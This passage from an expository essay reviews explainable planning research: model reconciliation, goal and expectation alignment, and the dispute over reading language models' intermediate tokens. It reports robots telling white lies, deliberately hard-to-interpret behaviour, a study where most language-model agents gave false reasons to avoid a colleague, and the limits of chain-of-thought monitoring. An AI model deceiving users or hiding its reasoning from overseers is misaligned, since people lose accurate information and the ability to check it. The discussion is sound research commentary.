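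Krarup and colleagues also assume that the person and the planner largely agree about what actions require and do, and differ mainly in their preferences. This assumption fails in the Fetch example. If the person asks why the robot tucks its arm, the system forbids tucking, which leaves no possible plan. The person learns that the robot has to tuck its arm, but not why. Krarup and colleagues leave such cases to future work.

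*Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (Sarwar, 2025) applies model reconciliation to tasks that have no solution, in systems that combine separate steps with continuous change, such as the rising water level in a tank. The method looks for a smallest set of constraints that cannot all hold at once and uses them to correct the person's model. Since there is no plan to justify, neither the agent nor the person has to find an optimal one.

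## What the approach says about alignment and interpretability

Explicable planning and model reconciliation both take the agent's goal as given. An agent with the wrong goal could behave as people expect, or explain its plan flawlessly, and still do something nobody wants. AI safety researchers call this the value alignment problem, the challenge of ensuring that an agent pursuing its stated objective also does what its user really wants.

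In his address, Kambhampati says AI researchers have a responsibility to design agents that "can and will get along with us", but he doesn't say what such agents should value. His former student Sarath Sreedharan, working with Malek Mechergui, later linked the approach to alignment. They argue that people often misstate their goals because they misjudge the agent.

### Expected behaviour and wanted outcome

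In *Goal Alignment*, Mechergui and Sreedharan (2023) imagine a user who asks a household robot for a cup of tea. The nearest leaves, at the bottom of the cupboard, are poor. The user wants good tea but doesn't say so. They suggest that the robot climb a ladder, fetch the good leaves and make the tea. The user doesn't know that the robot can't climb ladders.

The robot can still learn from the plan. It simulates the plan in M_h^R, where it is able to climb, and looks at the final state S. If G is the stated goal and G\* is what the user really wants, then

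G ⊆ G\* ⊆ S.

S includes the good leaves, but also irrelevant facts such as the position of the ladder, so the robot has to ask which facts matter. It can't just ask whether tea is all the user wants, because people don't think to mention requirements they can't imagine anyone breaking, for example that tea should contain water.

Once the robot knows the goal, it can choose its own way to reach it. Explicable planning tries to match the behaviour a person expects, whereas Mechergui and Sreedharan aim only for the expected outcome. A robot making tea might follow every expected step but use the wrong leaves, or it might make excellent tea in a way that baffles the person watching. In the blocked-path example, the robot's detour achieves the outcome the commander wants but isn't the behaviour the commander expects, so the robot also needs to explain itself.

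Mechergui and Sreedharan treat the question of which goals an agent should have as separate. Their method would work just as well for a user with a harmful goal.

### Expectation alignment

*Expectation Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2024) extends the idea to agents that follow a reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each state. The agent looks for an optimal policy, a rule for choosing actions that maximizes expected total reward, with later rewards counting for less.

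The reward function is based on the person's expectations about which states the agent will visit. If x(s) is how often a policy visits state s, with later visits counting for less, then "never go there" means x(s) = 0 and "make sure you get there" means x(s) > 0.

- A reward function is *human-sufficient* if every policy that the person thinks the agent might choose meets all their expectations in M_h^R. In other words, it looks right to the person.
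- A human-sufficient reward function is *misspecified* if at least one policy that is optimal for it in M^R breaks an expectation.

Their Theorem 1 is that in some situations every human-sufficient reward function is misspecified, and one example is enough to prove it. An agent can press switch A, which leads to an unsafe state, or switch B, which leads to a safe one, and it can't act again after either. The person wants the agent to reach the safe state but wrongly believes that A leads there.

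1. The agent acts only once, so all that matters in the reward function is the reward for pressing A, r_A, and the reward for pressing B, r_B.
2. The person expects the agent to press a switch with the highest reward. The function can look right to them only if they expect it to press A, which requires r_A ≥ r_B.
3. The two rewards are the same in M^R, so pressing A is optimal there too. But in M^R it leads to the unsafe state, so the function is misspecified.

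The agent is certain to press B only if r_B is greater than r_A. The person would reject such a reward function, because in M_h^R it leads the agent to the unsafe state. So no reward function both looks right to the person and reliably produces the result they want, even though the agent could easily reach the safe state.

The example depends on rewarding the agent for pressing a switch. If the person could reward it for reaching the safe state instead, the same reward function would work in both models, and the agent would press B. The theorem proves that such situations exist, but not that they are common.

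This affects the comparison with two older approaches by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues. In *inverse reward design* (2017), the agent treats the stated reward function as evidence of the true one and tries to infer it. In an *assistance game* (2016), the agent has no reward function of its own and tries to maximise its estimate of the person's. Mechergui and Sreedharan object that in the switch example no single function is true in both models, though they accept that recovering the person's function is enough if it leads to the same pattern of visits in both. One could reply that the person's true reward was for safety all along, and that the reward for pressing A expressed it poorly. Even then, the agent would need to know about the mix-up to interpret what the person wrote.

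Their own algorithm works backwards from the stated reward function to the expectations. If the person checked the function against M_h^R, every optimal policy in that model must avoid the forbidden states and visit the required ones. The agent uses this to list the states that might be forbidden and those that might be required, then looks for a policy in M^R that respects both lists. If it can't find one, it asks the person about the states that cause the conflict.

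In simulated grid worlds of up to 144 squares, the agent needed between 1.4 and 14.3 questions on average, depending on the task and grid size. A version of inverse reward design, which can't ask questions, broke between 0.9 and 6 expectations on average. This comparison is weak because the researchers left out the original method's main inference step. The experiments also involved no human participants. The agent knew M_h^R exactly and always received correct answers, and its guarantee of never breaking an expectation depends on both.

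A follow-up paper, *Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models* (2025), applies the idea to subgoals that users leave out because they understand the task differently from the agent.

### White lies and obscured behaviour

Kambhampati acknowledges in the address that an agent could use model reconciliation to tell white lies, by moving M_h^R towards a model other than M^R. His example is a personal assistant that knows its user well and misleads them into eating healthily. The agent would only have to drop the rule that every change to M_h^R must agree with M^R. A search for the shortest explanation might then favour a lie because it is shorter than a true explanation.

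Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2019), in *(When) Can AI Bots Lie?*, describe such a case. A rescuer takes a convoluted route around several heaps of rubble, and a teammate asks why. To answer honestly, the rescuer has to mention every heap, but a single false claim, that a certain door is blocked, would also explain the route. In another scenario, a rescuer falsely reports that an area is clear so that a teammate will search elsewhere.

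They put these scenarios to three groups of about 50 people each. The first group judged a person who misled another person, the second a robot that misled a person, and the third a person who misled a robot. Opinion was split in all three groups, with most people clearly for or against. The first two groups gave almost identical answers overall, while the third was more tolerant. About 60% of the third group approved of the lie about the door. Approval of this lie fell when participants learned that the teammate would find out, except when the teammate was a robot. Participants were reacting to a hypothetical story, so their answers may not predict how people would feel about an agent that had really lied to them.

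Chakraborti and Kambhampati argue that this is more than a value alignment problem. The rescue robot may have exactly the objective its team wants and still lie because lying helps achieve it, so a better estimate of the objective wouldn't stop the lying. One could reply that honesty is among the team's values, so an objective without it is incomplete. Someone would still have to decide how much honesty matters when lives are at stake, which Chakraborti and Kambhampati see as an ethical question that no new algorithm will settle.

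Kambhampati and his colleagues compare a robot that deceives its user with a doctor who deceives patients for their own good, a practice that both doctors and patients now support much less than they used to. A placebo works only while the patient trusts the doctor, and patients lose that trust as the deception becomes widely known. An assistant that deceived someone who used it every day would have the same problem.

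The line between explaining and lying is not sharp. Sreedharan and colleagues reserve the word "lie" for information that the agent knows to be false, but they note that one could call a minimal explanation a lie by omission, since it may rely on the person's remaining false beliefs. For example, the Fetch robot that mentions only the arm rule leaves the person unaware of the torso rule.

An agent can also use M_h^R to hide its intentions. The address mentions work on behaviour that is deliberately hard to interpret, for use against adversaries. In the earlier tiled-floor example, a robot could step north first so that an onlooker can't tell whether it is heading for the mailbox or the charger.

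Language-model agents already mislead people without being told to. In *Trilemma*, Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi (2026) simulated a company where personal agents divide up work for four employees. Two employees, Alice and Carol, privately refuse to work with Bob because he has harassed them, but one of them has to. Another agent keeps asking for reasons. Of 140 agents acting for Alice or Carol, all running on models with publicly available weights, 135 tried to avoid Bob. Of these, 107 gave false or misleading reasons, such as that the other task suited Alice better.

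Taraz and colleagues describe this as a conflict between honesty, confidentiality and finishing the task. It also resembles the white lie about the door, because the agents made their choice look sensible by giving the others false information about it. But the lies were not very effective, and most runs ended without a valid division of the work.

### Explanations for engineers and for users

Honest explanations can also fail if they don't suit the person who receives them. Kambhampati complains that much research on explainable AI produces debugging tools for neural networks rather than explanations that help people work with AI. Many of these tools give what he calls pointing explanations, such as highlighting the part of a photo that led a network to classify it as an Alaskan husky.

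Pointing does little to explain a plan, because the agent would have to point at regions of both space and time. In the magazine version of the address, Kambhampati adds that pointing can fail even for a single image. If someone has doctored a picture of a school bus so that a network classifies it as an ostrich, highlighting part of the bus explains nothing.

These criticisms are fair if the explanation is for someone like the rescue commander, who wants to know why the robot took the detour. But engineers need to find out whether a system's explanation of itself is true. A planner's M^R is a list of statements that they can read and check. A neural network contains no such list, so they need tools for examining its internals.

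### The dispute over intermediate tokens

Many language models produce a long text before they answer, and this text looks like an explanation of the answer. In *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026) argue that users shouldn't assume these intermediate tokens show how the model thinks. Developers typically reward a model for correct answers and don't directly reward or penalise the tokens before them, so the text doesn't have to be valid or lead logically to the answer.

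Reasoning in ordinary language is hard to check for validity, so the group trained models on mazes. The training data contained each maze, the steps that the A\* search algorithm took to solve it, and the solution. The models learned to write similar steps before their answers, and a program could check these steps exactly. Valid steps were only loosely correlated with correct solutions. When the researchers swapped the steps between mazes in the training data, so that they no longer matched the problem, the resulting models did as well or better. The length of the text didn't reliably indicate effort either. A model trained on complex mazes often produced extremely long texts for trivial mazes without walls.

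Kambhampati and colleagues also report a study in which people couldn't check a model's answers themselves. Participants accepted more wrong answers when they saw the intermediate tokens, or a summary of them, than when they saw only the answer. The group therefore recommends that users rely on independent checks of the answer.

The argument doesn't cover explanations that a model writes afterwards, commands that it sends to other software, or research into how intermediate tokens help the model itself. Kambhampati and colleagues claim that users can't count on the tokens to mean what they seem to mean, not that the tokens never do. Their position fits with human-aware AI, although they don't present it as part of that work. In model reconciliation, an AI system chooses what to say according to what the listener believes, whereas the training they describe does nothing to adapt intermediate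 tokens to a reader.

An earlier study from the group, *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025), compared what helps models with what helps people. Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati trained four small language models to answer questions about events that happen at the same time. They repeated the training with each of four kinds of text, or "traces", between question and answer. One kind was intermediate tokens from DeepSeek R1, which shows them in full. For each kind, 25 people read and rated five examples.

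| Type of trace | "I could follow each step" (out of 5) | Mental demand (lower is easier) |
|---|---|---|
| R1's intermediate tokens | 3.46 | 4.65 |
| Summaries of R1's tokens | 4.54 | 2.87 |
| Explanations written afterwards | 4.28 | 2.92 |
| Correct steps generated by an algorithm | **4.84** | **2.31** |

Training on R1's tokens produced the most accurate model in three of the four cases, yet readers gave those tokens the lowest scores on every measure of interpretability. The algorithm's correct steps had the highest scores but were among the least useful for training. So the text that trains a model best may be hard for people to read. This doesn't settle whether R1's tokens reflect how R1 reached its answers, because a tedious text can still be accurate. Readers also said whether they could anticipate the next steps, but nobody tested whether they could.

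Looking at how language models work, researchers outside Kambhampati's group have reached a similar view, that intermediate tokens can be necessary for an answer without explaining it. *State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) compares a model to someone who solves a problem on a whiteboard but loses their memory every ten seconds. Each time, they can read the board and add one word. They need their notes to reach the answer, but the notes may leave out most of the work or use a private code.

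Other researchers think the tokens are worth reading anyway. In a 2025 appeal that Kambhampati and colleagues criticise, Korbak and colleagues asked leading developers to keep the tokens readable enough for people to monitor models, though they called this opportunity fragile. Monitoring is useful even if the text only sometimes reveals bad behaviour, whereas a user who trusts an answer because of the text before it needs that text to be sound.

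*Trilemma* offers some support for monitoring. The agents' intermediate tokens frequently included acknowledgements of evidence against their claims, followed by the conclusion that the claims weren't false, which could have alerted an overseer. Still, Taraz and colleagues treat the tokens only as supporting evidence, because the tokens don't always reflect what drives the model's behaviour.

Kambhampati and colleagues advise against relying on such monitoring in safety-critical settings until there is better evidence that the tokens correspond to the model's internal computations. They would rather have a third party verify the model's decisions. That would catch an agent that lies about Alice's experience, though it might miss one that presents a true but minor consideration as the real reason, which some agents in *Trilemma* also did.

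### Agentic interpretability

A language model can also explain itself in conversation. In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) propose that the model should take the initiative, as a good teacher does. Over several turns, it would build a mental model of what the user knows and misunderstands, and use this to improve the user's mental model of the language model. For instance, a chess system could use puzzles just beyond a grandmaster's current ability to teach them an idea that no human player has had.

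Kim and colleagues' proposal comes close to human-aware AI, since the explanation depends on the listener's beliefs and both proposals appeal to how human teams work. But a planner can check that its corrections make a plan optimal in the person's model. A language model's picture of its user may be only implicit in the conversation, and there is no comparable test of whether its explanation is complete. Kim and colleagues expect evaluation to be difficult, because the user's replies shape the explanation and no two conversations will be the same. They also mention that chains of thought help people build mental models of machines, a claim Kambhampati and colleagues would dispute.

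The proposal depends on a cooperative model. A detailed picture of the user's beliefs would be just as useful for deceiving the user, as the white-lie examples show. Kim and colleagues think methods for inspecting a network's internals are better suited to high-stakes uses of models that may be deceptive. They suggest that researchers could combine the two approaches by questioning a model while altering its internals, much as surgeons talk to a patient during awake brain surgery. A deceptive model would then have to keep its explanations consistent with changes the researchers can observe.
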